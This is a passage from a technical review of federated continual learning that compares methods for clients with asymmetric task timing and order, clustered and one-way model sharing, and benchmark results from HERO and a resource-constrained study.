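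*Multimodal Online Federated Learning with Modality Missing in Internet of Things* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a method that is both federated and continual. It deals with sensors that fail now and then while data keep arriving. When all inputs are present, each client averages its features into a prototype for each class and kind of input, and the server keeps a running average of these prototypes over all rounds. When a sensor fails, the client replaces each example's missing features with the prototype for the class given by its label.

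They also prove a bound on *regret*, which is the total loss over all rounds minus the loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. With all inputs present, the bound over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Missing inputs add a term proportional to $T(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a lower limit on the share of inputs that clients have, so the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret approaches zero, however long training lasts. The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

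In the experiments, five clients trained either on phone motion data from two sensors or on social media posts with a picture and text. One input was missing in half of the rounds. Replacing it with prototypes worked better than replacing it with zeros, which worked better than leaving it out. Late in training, the model using prototypes beat one that had every input in every round. Accuracy dropped sharply when an input was missing in 70% of the rounds.

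The method has two limits for continual learning. The client needs the label to choose a prototype, so the method can fill gaps in labelled training data but not in the data of a patient whose diagnosis is unknown. The running average also gives every round the same weight, so after 100 rounds a new one counts for only about 1%, and the average adapts slowly if the features are changing.

The data stream also changed little. In each round, 20 new examples replaced the 20 oldest at each client, but they came from a fixed pool, so no new classes arrived and no old ones disappeared. All clients lost the same input at the same time, and no client permanently lacked an input. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether a model can keep learning through sensor failures, but not whether it forgets what it learned from a sensor that only some clients have.

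## Asymmetric data: clients that learn different things at different times

In most of the experiments described so far, all clients move on to the next task together. In practice, new data reach clients at different times. A new flu strain can reach the hospitals of one city weeks before those of another, and a phone's owner may move abroad and start typing in a new language on any day.

These asymmetries take three forms. In an asymmetry of *time*, the data distribution changes at some clients before others. *Variational Bayes for Federated Continual Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) also includes clients whose data drift gradually, each at its own speed. In an asymmetry of *order*, clients meet the same tasks in different sequences, so a task that is new to one client may be old to another. In an asymmetry of *quality or quantity*, some clients have much better or more plentiful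 data than others, as a research hospital might compared with a small clinic. FedAvg weights clients only by how much data they have, so it gives blurred scans the same weight as sharp ones and ignores which task each client is on.

### Two clients with reversed task orders

Suppose again that the model is a single number $w$, and that the loss on a task is the squared distance from $w$ to the task's best value, which is 0 for task X and 4 for task Y. Clients A and B have equal amounts of data and keep none of it after a task ends. If both learn X and then Y, the server's average is 0 after the first stage and 4 after the second. If B instead learns Y and then X, A returns 0 and B returns 4 in the first stage, and they swap in the second, so the server's average is 2 after each stage.

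| | Both learn X, then Y | A learns X, then Y; B learns Y, then X |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model after stage 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shared model after stage 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Final loss on X | 16 | 4 |
| Final loss on Y | 0 | 4 |
| Average final loss | 8 | 4 |

When A and B learn X and Y in opposite orders, the average in stage 2 combines A's new knowledge of Y with B's new knowledge of X, which A is forgetting. B's data therefore act as a replay memory for A. However, the shared model is never good at A's current task. In stage 1, when A needs a model for X, the shared model has a loss of 4 on X instead of 0.

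A difference in timing alone protects less against forgetting. If both clients learn X and then Y, but B switches one stage earlier, the average is 2 while A is still training on X. Once A switches too, neither client is training on X and the model ends at 4.

Mixing can also do harm. Suppose the model classifies a task's images correctly only if $w$ is within 1 of the task's best value. At $w=2$, the clients with reversed orders have a model that fails on both tasks, while the clients with the same order have one that works for Y. If the best value for Y were 1.5 instead of 4, the clients with reversed orders would end at $w=0.75$, which is good enough for both tasks, and the clients with the same order would end at $w=1.5$, which fails on X. Averaging therefore helps if the averaged model still works for both tasks.

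In the master's thesis *Asymmetric Clustering in Federated Continual Learning*, Zhang (2024) compared training over ten time steps when all devices had the same kind of data at each step and when they could have different kinds at once. For one method, EWC combined with FedProx, having both kinds at once lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 90.2% on MNIST and from 63.1% to 50.9% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, when the two kinds were different halves of the ten classes. When they were the same digits with contradictory labels (one group of devices labels a picture of a 0 as "1"), the method's accuracy on MNIST fell from 90.3% to 49.2%.

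No single model can match both labellings, so 49.2% is about what a model would score by getting one of them right. The 90.3% must then come from testing each step on the labels that applied at that step. It measures how well the model adapted and is little evidence of what it remembered.

### Independent schedules and drift without boundaries

Shenaj, Toldo and colleagues (2023), in *Asynchronous Federated Continual Learning*, gave every client its own random task order and its own number of rounds per task. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and let five clients train in each round, so at most half of the classes were present at any time. With 50 clients, FedAvg reached 2.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 1%. Their method, FedSpace, works as follows:

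1. Before the clients start, the server pretrains the network on fractals, which are images generated by formulas, in 1,000 artificial classes. This gives all clients a common set of features without using anyone's data.
2. Each participating client sends the prototypes of its current classes, along with a radius $r$ that describes how widely the features spread around them. The server averages the prototypes across clients. If it already has a prototype for a class, it moves it a tenth of the way towards the new average.
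3. For a class $c$ that the client does not currently have, the client takes the server's prototype $e_c$ and creates artificial features $e_c + r\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. It trains the last layer to classify these as $c$, which counteracts the steady downward push on missing classes described in the previous section.
4. A contrastive loss, like those in FedMAC, groups the features by class. The artificial features take part too, so a client that starts on bicycles learns to keep them away from the lorries that other clients learned earlier.
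5. The server averages the clients' models, and then averages the result with its own previous model. This amounts to making only half of the change that FedAvg would make.

With 50 clients, FedSpace reached 37.2% accuracy, against 29.1% for PASS, a prototype method for central continual learning that Shenaj and co-authors combined with FedAvg. With 500 clients, FedSpace reached 28.4% and PASS 13.4%. In the ablation, the cautious averaging in step 5 helped most with 500 clients, where removing it lowered accuracy by 11 points. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points with 50 clients but raised it by 1.9 points with 100. Sharing prototypes raised accuracy by four to six points at all three client counts. FedSpace has the same weakness as replaying features under a changing prompt. If no participating client has a class for a long time, the prototype for that class stays the same while the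 network's features change.

Clients in FedSpace still move from one distinct task to the next. Yao and co-authors designed FedBNN to work without task boundaries. It uses a Bayesian neural network, which gives each weight a bell curve instead of a single value. The curve has a mean and a *precision* (one divided by the variance), which measures how certain the model is about that weight. The shared curves from the last round serve as the starting belief, or *prior*, for the next.

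For example, suppose a weight has mean 1 and precision 2. After local training, client A has mean 2 and precision 4, and client B has mean 0 and precision 3. Both results include the prior, so combining them directly would count it twice. Each client therefore removes it first. A's own data contributed a precision of $4-2=2$, centred on $(4\times2-2\times1)/2=3$. B's contributed a precision of $3-2=1$, centred on $(3\times0-2\times1)/1=-2$. The server adds these contributions to a single copy of the prior, which gives a precision of $2+2+1=5$ and a mean of

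$$\frac{2\times1+2\times3+1\times(-2)}{5}=1.2.$$

FedBNN uses the pooled importance rule from the section on weight penalties, with precision as the measure of importance. But it applies the rule in every round, so it doesn't matter when a client's data changed or whether they are still drifting. For new classes, clients share a library of output weights and load only those for the classes in the current batch.

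Yao and co-authors tested FedBNN with 100 clients, ten per round. When the classes of Tiny-ImageNet emerged gradually, FedBNN finished with 19.5% accuracy, against 17.4% for distillation on each client, 8.4% for EWC and 2.3% for FedAvg. When all clients switched tasks abruptly and at the same time, FedBNN reached 12.9% on the same dataset and distillation 9.5%. Gradual change was apparently easier for both methods, perhaps because old and new classes overlap for a while, as they do with the reversed orders above. The main experiments don't separately test clients that switch tasks before the others.

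If clients train on the same images for 20 rounds, the rule counts those images as 20 new sets of evidence. Under the exact formula, the precision then keeps rising, and the model responds less and less to later data.

Clients can also detect the boundaries themselves. In *Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning* (2026), each client runs a detector that recognises when its inputs no longer resemble earlier ones, and a clustering step then estimates how many new classes have arrived. This lets prompt-based methods run without an announcement of each boundary, but a detector designed for sudden changes is poorly suited to slow drift.

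### Tasks that return and knowledge that misleads

With independent schedules, a client may also meet a task again after months without it. This ought to help, but in a test with ten clients, GLFC did clearly worse when tasks recurred than when each came only once. Wang, Liu and Li (2024), in *Traceable Federated Continual Learning*, ran this test and attribute the problem to methods that treat every returning task as new. In their own method, TagFed, each task has a marked part of the network:

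- **For a new task,** the client trains the free weights, prunes them until only about a tenth of each layer remains in use for the task, and freezes those. Later tasks can use the frozen weights but not change them.
- **For a returning task,** which the client recognises by comparing its mix of labels with those of earlier tasks, the client finds the marked weights and trains them further. It keeps a copy of the old values, because other tasks may depend on them.

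The server can't average networks whose frozen parts differ, so each client sends it the output of an intermediate layer and the network's final scores. The server sorts these into groups by task, trains one model per group, and sends back that model's predictions. The clients then distil these predictions into their own networks. This lets two hospitals working on the same disease at the same time learn from each other without interference from a third working on something else.

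On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, TagFed reached 76.0% accuracy and GLFC 62.0%. With ten tasks, TagFed reached 78.4%, compared with 56.1% when it didn't trace returning tasks and 75.8% when the server didn't do its grouping, so most of the gain came from what each client does alone. TagFed's accuracy rose from 71.4% with two tasks to 78.4% with ten, although telling more classes apart is normally harder. This would make sense if the model knew which task each test image came from, as FedWeIT does. The network was also pretrained on ImageNet, and because each task uses a tenth of the weights, none are free for an eleventh task.

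TagFed assumes that old knowledge is worth keeping. *Accurate Forgetting for Heterogeneous Federated Continual Learning* (Wuerkaixi, Cui and colleagues, 2024) argues that forgetting isn't always harmful, because clients may have unrelated or even conflicting tasks. If client B's labels contradict client A's, faithfully replaying what the shared model learned from B keeps training A's model toward the wrong labels.

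Wuerkaixi and colleagues therefore estimate how credible earlier knowledge is using a *normalising flow*, a network of reversible steps that turn data into simple random noise. Running the network forwards gives the probability density of any example, and running it backwards generates data. For example, if a flow for a single feature $x$ computes $z=(x-5)/2$, where $z$ follows the standard bell curve, the density is 0.20 at $x=5$ and 0.002 at $x=11$. A training rule can then give the typical old feature 90 times the weight of the unusual one. However, this density measures only how typical the features are, and a typical picture of a dog can still have a label that contradicts another client's.

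*Adaptive Multi-factor Forgetting for Heterogeneous Federated Continual Learning* builds on the same idea, but rates generated features in three ways instead of one and adjusts how much it forgets depending on how much the clients differ. Its reported advantage is largest when clients differ greatly or the data are noisy. However, *Improving Generalization in Heterogeneous Federated Continual Learning via Spatio-Temporal Gradient Matching* argues that generative replay itself suffers from catastrophic forgetting. Credibility scores cannot recover a class that the generator has forgotten. Selective forgetting also risks discarding useful data from unusual clients. For example, if only one hospital treats a rare disease, its data look atypical to every other client and could be forgotten for that reason.

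### When earlier clients have left

The most extreme time asymmetry occurs when a client has stopped taking part. For example, a hospital may finish its study and delete its records while others are just joining. Peng, Men and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Federated Continual Segmentation with Evolving Clients and Label Spaces*, let such a hospital contribute through its last model. The models perform segmentation, which means marking the extent of organs and tumours, in abdominal CT scans.

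In their method, CA-MMDS, each client trains a model once on its own scans and uploads it. The server keeps all the uploaded models in an archive. Whenever a client joins or updates its model, the server runs the archived models on a public set of unlabelled scans, combines their answers into pseudo-labels, and trains a new shared model on these. For each structure $c$ and scan, the weight of an archived model is proportional to the product of four scores:

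$$\text{ownership} \times \text{freshness} \times \text{confidence} \times \text{compatibility}.$$

Ownership is 1 if the model was trained on structure $c$ and 0 otherwise. Freshness falls exponentially with the model's age. Confidence is high when the model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and compatibility is high when the scan produces signals in the network similar to those from the client's own scans. If a recent model scores $1\times1\times0.5\times0.8=0.4$ and an older one scores $1\times0.5\times0.8\times0.25=0.1$, dividing each score by their sum gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the recent model gives a point in the scan a 0.9 probability of being liver and the older one gives it 0.4, the pseudo-label for that point is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.4=0.8$.

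Peng and co-authors simulated five stages. Two clients took part in the first, three more joined one at a time, and in the fifth the last client to join added new structures, bringing the total to 19 structures. The clients uploaded six models and the server sent out 19, for a total of 25 transmissions. FedAvg with 1,000 rounds per stage needed 38,000 transmissions, and every earlier client had to stay online with its old data. The scores below are Dice coefficients, which measure the overlap between the marked and true regions from 0 to 100.

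| Method | Transmissions | All structures | Organs | Tumours and other pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data at once | – | 79.0 | 84.7 | 57.5 |
| FedAvg | 38,000 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 53.0 |
| FedAvg, 10 rounds per stage | 380 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| Archived models, equal weights | 25 | 66.3 | 78.5 | 20.6 |
| CA-MMDS | 25 | 67.5 | 79.7 | 21.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the archive, and the four scores add 1.2 points to a simple average of the models trained on the structure. The loss on organs is moderate, but on pathology it is severe enough to make the shared model of little use for finding tumours. Peng and co-authors suspect this is because the public scans show mostly healthy organs, so the archived models' outputs on them reveal little of what the models learned about disease. Adding scans of liver cancer patients raised the pathology score to between 28 and 29, and halving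 the original public set lowered it to 12.0. Like CFeD, the method needs public data that resemble the private data, including the diseases. The server must also hold each client's model separately, so it can't use secure aggregation to hide them.

### Groups that share a model, and groups that share in one direction

Apart from TagFed, all the methods so far in this section train one shared model for all clients. *Clustered* federated learning instead divides the clients into groups with similar data and trains one model per group. If clients' data change, their groups must change too.

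Domini, Aguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *C2FL*, consider devices that move, such as cars or drones. Devices in the same region record similar data, and a device that crosses into another region meets a new distribution at once. There is no central server. Nearby devices elect a leader, which averages their models and returns the result. A device that moves away simply falls under another leader. It takes its stored examples from earlier regions along and replays them, and after each round it blends its own model with the regional one:

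$$w \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{own}} + \alpha\, w_{\text{region}}, \qquad \alpha=\min\Bigl(0.3,\ \frac{\text{rounds spent in the region}}{30}\Bigr).$$

After three rounds in a region, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and from the ninth round on it is 0.3, so a newcomer's knowledge of other regions isn't overwritten on arrival.

The test had 50 devices in four regions with different sets of handwritten characters. Every 30 rounds, a fifth of the devices moved to another region. Without replay, a device that moved was accurate only on the region it was in. Replay without sharing did better over the whole run than sharing without replay, but worse during the first 30 rounds, before any device had moved. C2FL, which uses both replay and sharing, had the highest accuracy summed over the regions, averaged over ten repetitions. The devices never had to delete a stored example, and the borders between regions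 were abrupt, so the experiment provides little evidence about small memories or gradual transitions.

C2FL's groups are symmetric, because every member both gives and receives. Zhang argues that this is the wrong arrangement for the research hospital and the clinic. Suppose each makes 100 measurements of the same quantity, with an error variance of 1 at the hospital and 9 at the clinic. The average of the hospital's measurements has a variance of $1/100=0.01$, and the clinic's $9/100=0.09$. If they pool everything, the variance is

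$$\frac{100\times1+100\times9}{200^2}=0.025.$$

The clinic gains a lot, and the hospital is worse off than it was alone. If the pooled average goes only to the clinic and the hospital keeps its own, nobody loses. Zhang's method, FAACL, does this with models:

1. Each device trains a model and starts as its own cluster.
2. Every device in cluster 1 compares its own cluster's model with that of cluster 2 on held-out data, using a statistical test for paired measurements. If cluster 2's model is no worse for any of them, within a tolerance, cluster 2 becomes a *supporter* of cluster 1.
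3. If two clusters support each other, the server merges them. It keeps one of the two models at random, because networks that trained separately can solve the same problem with differently arranged weights, and their average may solve it badly.
4. If the support goes only one way, the supporter's devices help to train the other cluster's model but go on using their own.

In the continual version, a device that receives new data trains a fresh model and compares it first with the clusters the device belonged to earlier, then with all current ones. If none fits, the device starts a new cluster. When a task returns, the device therefore goes back to the right model, much as in TagFed.

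These are the results for fixed data, compared with FedAvg and the best of five other clustering methods:

| Data | FedAvg | Best other clustering | FAACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix everywhere (CIFAR-10) | 73.3% | 72.7% | 72.5% |
| Contradictory labels (MNIST) | 51.4% | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Noisy images at some devices (CIFAR-10) | 52.9% | 54.6% | 55.7% |
| Little data at some devices, slightly different labels (CIFAR-10) | 58.5% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
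| Handwriting, one writer per device | 62.0% | 67.9% | 69.3% |
| Tweets, one author per device | 70.5% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

Most of the gain over FedAvg comes from grouping the clients. Allowing one-way support adds one to two points where the data are asymmetric. In the continual experiments with different kinds of data at once, FAACL beat the best rival on MNIST by 3.0 points with noisy images and by 1.5 points with unequal amounts of data. Finding the clusters requires much more communication. With 20 devices, FAACL sent up to 101 MB per round for the first five rounds and about 20 MB per round after that, compared with 16 MB for FedAvg. Zhang also had to tune the tolerance for each dataset and type of asymmetry, from 0.1 to 0.7, and lists this sensitivity as a limitation.

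### One global model or several

Yao and co-authors prefer one model because the server can use it to make predictions and a new client can use it at once. A single model also learns from everybody's data, whereas clusters divide the data up, so all the clustering methods did slightly worse than FedAvg in the first row of the table. When clients differ only in when or in what order they learn, the case for separate models is weak, because the clients end up needing the same knowledge. Tang and colleagues provide the clearest support for this, since their closed-form classifier is the same however the timing or order differs. In their experiments, its knowledge of old tasks improved as new ones arrived, while it declined under every method that trains by gradient descent.

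The argument for training several models is that clients' data can contradict each other. If half of the clients label a picture "0" and the other half label the same picture "1", neither better averaging nor a closed-form method can resolve the conflict. A ridge classifier would score both answers at 0.5. Yao and co-authors accept this limit. They assume that all clients' drift follows a *global trend*, and consider federated continual learning unsuitable where it doesn't. They justify the assumption by saying that trends are common in society, which is plausible for the words people type on their phones but less so for hospitals that use different diagnostic criteria.

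A single model can resolve many contradictions if it receives the relevant context as input. For example, the two labels for a scan no longer conflict if the model also receives each hospital's diagnostic criteria. This works only if someone has identified and recorded that context, which clustering doesn't require.

Training several models divides the data among them, but adapting the number of clusters can reduce this problem. When all devices had the same mix of data, FAACL ended with one cluster and was less than a point behind FedAvg on all four datasets. A new client can also test the existing models and join the cluster that suits it, but this requires labelled examples, which a clinic that has just joined may not have.

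Whether to train one shared model or separate ones therefore depends mainly on whether clients disagree about the right answer or have only learned different things so far. When clients learned on independent schedules, FedSpace raised FedAvg's 2.9% to 37.2% while still using a single model, so FedAvg's low result did not show a need for separate ones. With contradictory labels, FedAvg's single model ended more than 40 points behind FAACL on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of handwritten letters, but only 3.5 points behind on CIFAR-10. Peng and co-authors propose combining the two approaches by having each hospital use its own model for the structures it has annotated and the shared one for everything else, so that it keeps its own standards but still benefits from the other hospitals.

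## How the methods compare under equal conditions

Most of the accuracies so far come from the papers that introduced the methods. Those papers use different networks, numbers of clients and memory sizes, so their scores are hard to compare. Two studies ran many methods under common rules. HERO, the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, gives every method the same stream of data, but doesn't equalise their budgets. A study of resource limits gives every method the same budget of memory, computation and labels, but uses only one degree of data skew per dataset.

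### HERO: one stream for every method

HERO generates a stream once and saves it, including which clients take part in each round, so that every method trains on the same stream. The stream covers 20 clients and ten tasks made from CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Each stage lasts 40 rounds. Five clients take part in each round, and each makes five passes over its data. Nguyen and colleagues repeated every run with five random seeds.

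The experiments varied two parameters independently. The skew parameter $\alpha$ was 100, 10 or 0.1, with 0.1 the most skewed. The task-order mismatch $\rho$ was 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 means that all clients follow the same order. At $\rho=1$, two clients had a given pair of tasks in opposite orders in 49% of cases. Random orders would give 50% on average, so the clients' orders were roughly random, not reversed as in the toy example of the previous section.

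The table gives the CIFAR-100 results for the easy setting ($\alpha=100$, $\rho=0$) and the hardest one ($\alpha=0.1$, $\rho=1$). Re-Fed+ is a later version of Re-Fed.

| Method | Final accuracy, easy → hardest | Forgetting (points), easy → hardest | Accuracy of worst tenth of clients, easy → hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 34.2% → 20.7% | 55.4 → 70.4 | 31.8% → 12.4% |
| FedAvg | 37.4% → 22.7% | 57.2 → 72.8 | 34.5% → 13.2% |
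| TARGET | 32.8% → 25.4% | 36.4 → 51.3 | 30.1% → 18.9% |
| MFCL | 44.8% → 31.8% | 32.6 → 47.9 | 41.4% → 22.8% |
| LANDER | 43.2% → 33.8% | 25.6 → 38.7 | 40.8% → 27.6% |
| GLFC | 50.1% → 32.6% | 34.3 → 50.6 | 47.6% → 22.5% |
| Re-Fed+ | 47.9% → 36.2% | 28.2 → 40.5 | 44.4% → 28.4% |
| LGA | 49.7% → 42.0% | 25.4 → 35.4 | 46.8% → 34.7% |
| TagFed | 50.7% → 42.8% | 24.6 → 34.3 | 47.9% → 35.9% |
| FedCBDR | 53.9% → 39.7% | 22.7 → 39.9 | 50.9% → 31.9% |

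FedCBDR, which lets the server coordinate the clients' replay memories, leads by 3.2 points in the easy setting. TagFed, which recognises returning tasks, leads FedCBDR by 3.1 points in the hardest setting. This reversal is probably real, since the spread between seeds is about two points for each method, and it also appears on Tiny-ImageNet. The gap between TagFed and LGA is too small to be meaningful. Averaged over all nine combinations of skew and mismatch, FedCBDR reaches 47.5% and TagFed 47.2%, so the overall averages don't show the reversal.

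The worst-served clients lose the most. TagFed does slightly better on its worst-served tenth of clients in the hardest setting (35.9%) than FedAvg does on its own worst-served tenth in the easy setting (34.5%). Federation alone helps little, since FedAvg beats clients that never communicate by only two or three points.

The table in Nguyen and colleagues' paper contradicts their claim that specialised methods consistently outperform FedAvg and isolated clients. In the easy setting, TARGET scores 4.6 points below FedAvg and 1.4 points below clients training alone. It also trails FedAvg in the medium setting ($\alpha=10$, $\rho=0.5$), with skew alone, and with order mismatch alone, and beats it only when skew and order mismatch are both at their strongest. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, TARGET beats FedAvg in every setting.

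### Skew and task order do different damage

HERO's most useful result is the separation of the two difficulties. These are the average changes on CIFAR-100 relative to the easy setting, over all ten methods:

| What changes | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong skew only | −7.4 | +8.8 | −11.4 |
| Different task orders only | −8.6 | +11.5 | −8.2 |
| Both | −11.7 | +14.0 | −16.8 |

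Skew hurts the worst-performing clients most, and order mismatch causes more forgetting. In HERO, clients on different tasks pull the model in conflicting directions more than they help each other remember, at least when task orders are random. The previous section's toy example left this question open. Skew and order mismatch together reduce accuracy by less than the sum of their separate losses.

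TagFed and LGA are the only methods that lose less accuracy to mismatched orders (about 5 points) than to skew (about 6.5). FedCBDR loses more to mismatched orders (12.8 points) than to skew (8.0), plausibly because it treats old and new classes differently during training, and when clients follow different orders, a class that is new to one client is old to another.

### What HERO leaves uncontrolled

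HERO's list of training settings doesn't name the network, and each method's replay memory is in the released configuration files. HERO compares methods that store real images with methods that store none, which may explain some of FedCBDR's lead over MFCL or LANDER.

The network matters because some of the scores are surprisingly high. By HERO's definitions, final accuracy plus average forgetting equals the model's best accuracy on each task, averaged over the tasks. This sum is $37.4+57.2=94.6\%$ for FedAvg in the easy setting and 89.6% for clients training alone, although each client has only about 25 training images per class. A small network trained from scratch on so few images would not normally come close to that, even with only ten classes to choose from.

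FedAvg also retains more than one would expect. A model that remembered only the last of the ten tasks could score at most 10%, and a model without replay scored 9.4% in Qi and colleagues' experiments, described in the section on replay. The most likely explanation is that HERO starts from a pretrained network, although more lenient scoring could also explain it. Either way, HERO's ranking may not hold for networks trained from scratch.

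The specialised methods give up some accuracy on new tasks. By the same calculation, TagFed's average best accuracy is 75.3%, about 19 points below FedAvg's. Its final accuracy is higher than FedAvg's because it forgets less.

HERO moves all clients to their next task at the same time and eventually gives each client some data from every task. It therefore tests clients that receive tasks in different orders, but not clients that move through tasks at different speeds or never receive data from some classes.

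### The same budget for every method

In *Resource-Constrained Federated Continual Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited the number of stored examples, the number of training steps, and the share of data with labels. Any extra training or storage a method needs counts against these limits. For example, if a method divides 250 steps evenly between a generator and the classifier, the classifier gets only 125, and synthetic images take up the same memory as real ones.

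Li and colleagues used six datasets. In CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, new classes arrive over time. The other three keep the same classes but change the kind of image. One contains digits from four sources, and two contain office objects from three or four sources. On CIFAR-100, "ample" resources meant 1,000 stored examples, 900 training steps and labels for all the data. The study tested twelve methods with ample resources but only five (FedAvg, FedProx, FedCIL, FOT and FedWeIT) with all three resources scarce.

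| Dataset | FedAvg, ample | Best method, ample | Five methods, all scarce | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.9% | 46.5% (CFeD) | 7.1–10.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.1% | 28.4% (FOT) | 3.8–5.95% | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, top ten | 32.9% | 36.0% (Re-Fed) | 4.1–17.3% | 5% |
| Digits | 80.1% | 86.0% (AF-FCL) | 54.9–72.0% | 10% |
| Office-31 | 45.8% | 49.5% (Re-Fed) | 5.5–9.0% | 3% |
| Office-Caltech-10 | 50.6% | 55.1% (Re-Fed) | 7.1–9.9% | 10% |

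AF-FCL is Wuerkaixi and colleagues' selective forgetting method. The Tiny-ImageNet scores are top-10 accuracy, the share of answers in which the right class is among the model's ten highest-scoring classes, so they are not comparable with HERO's.

Even with ample resources, the best method beats FedAvg by only three to six points, and some of that lead is noise. GLFC reduces to FedAvg when there are no new classes, as in the last three datasets, so the two should score about the same there. They differ by 0.01, 1.0 and 1.8 points. With two runs per setting, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better.

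As in the earlier replay experiments, FedCIL's generators helped on simple images and hurt on varied ones. FedCIL beat FedAvg by 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on digits, but trailed it by 3.9 on Tiny-ImageNet.

With all three resources scarce, no method reached 6% accuracy on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 and Office-Caltech-10 the methods did no better than guessing, so their ranking there is meaningless. A useful comparison is possible only on the digits, where FedAvg lost 8 points and FedCIL lost 30. FedCIL's larger loss is consistent with the extra resources it needs to train a generator. Li and colleagues don't state the exact limits they used, so the test shows that accuracy can collapse when resources are scarce, but not how scarce they must be.

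### Which shortage hurts most

Li and colleagues also limited one resource at a time, and report these results as graphs.

The CIFAR-100 experiments compared memory sizes of 0, 300, 500 and 1,000 examples. A modest memory improved accuracy markedly, and further increases helped less and less. Methods that replay real images performed more consistently across datasets than those that replay synthetic ones.

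**Computation.** The comparison covered 250 to 900 training steps on CIFAR-100. FedAvg and FOT, which projects updates at the server, performed best with few steps. The other methods could overtake them only with many steps.

The methods were tested with 10%, 30%, 70% or 100% of the data labelled. Below 70%, adding labels improved most methods considerably, except on the digits, where a few labels were enough. The methods discarded unlabelled images, so the test measures the effect of having less data, not how well a method can use unlabelled data. On CIFAR-100, dividing the data among 20 clients and ten tasks leaves about 250 images per client and task. With 10% labelled, a client has about 25 images for ten new classes.

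Li and colleagues recommend distillation when resources are scarce, because it needs few stored examples. But in their tests of memory and computation together, computation was the main limit on distillation. Their advice therefore suits a device with little storage and an adequate processor better than one short of both.

Task order had a larger effect than the choice of method. Reversing the order of the image sources lowered FedAvg from 80.1% to 75.8% on digits and from 45.8% to 36.7% on Office-31. On digits, FOT went from almost three points ahead of FedAvg to 1.4 points behind. Most papers test one order, so a small lead may depend on that order.

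FOT's lead on CIFAR-100 is also not a like-for-like comparison. Most of the other methods used ResNet-18, but FOT gave unstable results with that network, so Li and colleagues ran it with AlexNet, an older design. CFeD, which distils on outside images, scored almost the same (28.4%) without switching to AlexNet, so a gain of about three points over FedAvg doesn't depend on FOT's network. Li and colleagues also modified FOT and FedWeIT to classify without being given the task label.

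### Why FedAvg scores 37% in one study and 25% in another

Both studies split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks over 20 clients, yet their results differ by 12 points. Skew may explain only part of this gap. HERO's easy setting has almost none ($\alpha=100$) and the resource study has some ($\alpha=1$), but HERO's FedAvg still scored 29.4% under much stronger skew ($\alpha=0.1$) when all clients kept the same task order.

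Stored examples can't explain the gap either. The resource study lists FedAvg among the methods that keep old examples, while HERO's FedAvg has no continual learning component, so replay should have given the resource study higher scores. The remaining differences are the local training, the network and the scoring. Clients in the resource study made 20 passes over their data per round, compared with five in HERO, which gave their models more time to drift apart and overwrite old classes. HERO probably used a pretrained network, which would raise its scores. Neither study varied these factors, so their relative importance is unclear.

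Two further comparisons show how much the rankings depend on test conditions. In their survey, Li and colleagues let every client keep 300 examples and trained for 100 rounds per task. Arockiaraj and colleagues tested FedRAN with only five clients and five tasks, starting from a pretrained ResNet-18. All figures are final accuracies on CIFAR-100, and the last column is for their mildest skew.

| Method | HERO, easy | Resource study, ample | Survey | FedRAN experiments |
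|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 37.4% | 25.1% | 27.2% | 17.1% |
| TARGET | 32.8% | 24.0% | 33.2% | 35.0% |
| GLFC | 50.1% | 26.7% | 33.2% | – |
| Re-Fed (HERO: Re-Fed+) | 47.9% | 27.6% | 33.0% | – |
| FOT | – | 28.4% | 36.2% | – |

TARGET is 4.6 points worse than FedAvg in HERO and 17.9 points better in the FedRAN experiments. The gap changes mainly because FedAvg's score varies by 20 points across the four columns, while TARGET's varies by 11. With five tasks, a model that remembers only the last one can score at most 20%, so FedAvg, at 17.1% in the FedRAN experiments, has forgotten nearly everything from the earlier tasks. Any method that retains something looks good by comparison, but the same method may not improve on FedAvg when FedAvg keeps stored examples or starts from a better network.

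A gain over FedAvg is informative only if we know how FedAvg was set up, and it's a poor basis for comparing two methods from different papers. Re-Fed beats FedAvg throughout this table, by 2.4 to 10.5 points. Yichen Li is the first author of Re-Fed, the resource study and the survey, so HERO is the more independent evidence.

### Communication, computation and memory

In the FedRAN experiments, the methods that train by gradient descent all sent about 4.3 GB per client and task, because they exchange a full model many times. Their computing times differed more. On CIFAR-100, FedAvg took 322 seconds per client and task, while EWC took 409, or 27% more, and gained 4.6 points under mild skew. A federated version of iCaRL, an older method that stores images and distils from the previous model, took 346 seconds and reached 62.5%, 45 points above FedAvg. Replay therefore gained far more accuracy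 than EWC for its extra computation. iCaRL came within about five points of FedRAN on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-R, a dataset of drawings and other renditions, it reached only 24.3% against FedRAN's 48.4%.

Continual methods don't seem to need many more rounds than FedAvg. In the survey by Li and colleagues, FedAvg took 839 rounds to reach its best accuracy on CIFAR-100, and the other eleven methods took between 830 and 870. These counts may be unreliable, because the survey reports 158 rounds for GLFC and 132 for FedAvg on Office-Caltech-10, even though the two have identical accuracies there, as expected.

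Methods that run for the same number of rounds can still send messages of different sizes. *Decentralized Dynamic Cooperation of Personalized Models for Federated Continual Learning* (2025) compares total traffic on four datasets and finds that methods with generative models, such as FedCIL, send more than FedAvg. SCAFFOLD, which corrects client drift, typically doubles the uploads. The paper's proposed method adds no traffic, because the clients and a coordinating third party keep the previous round's models and compute the updates from the difference.

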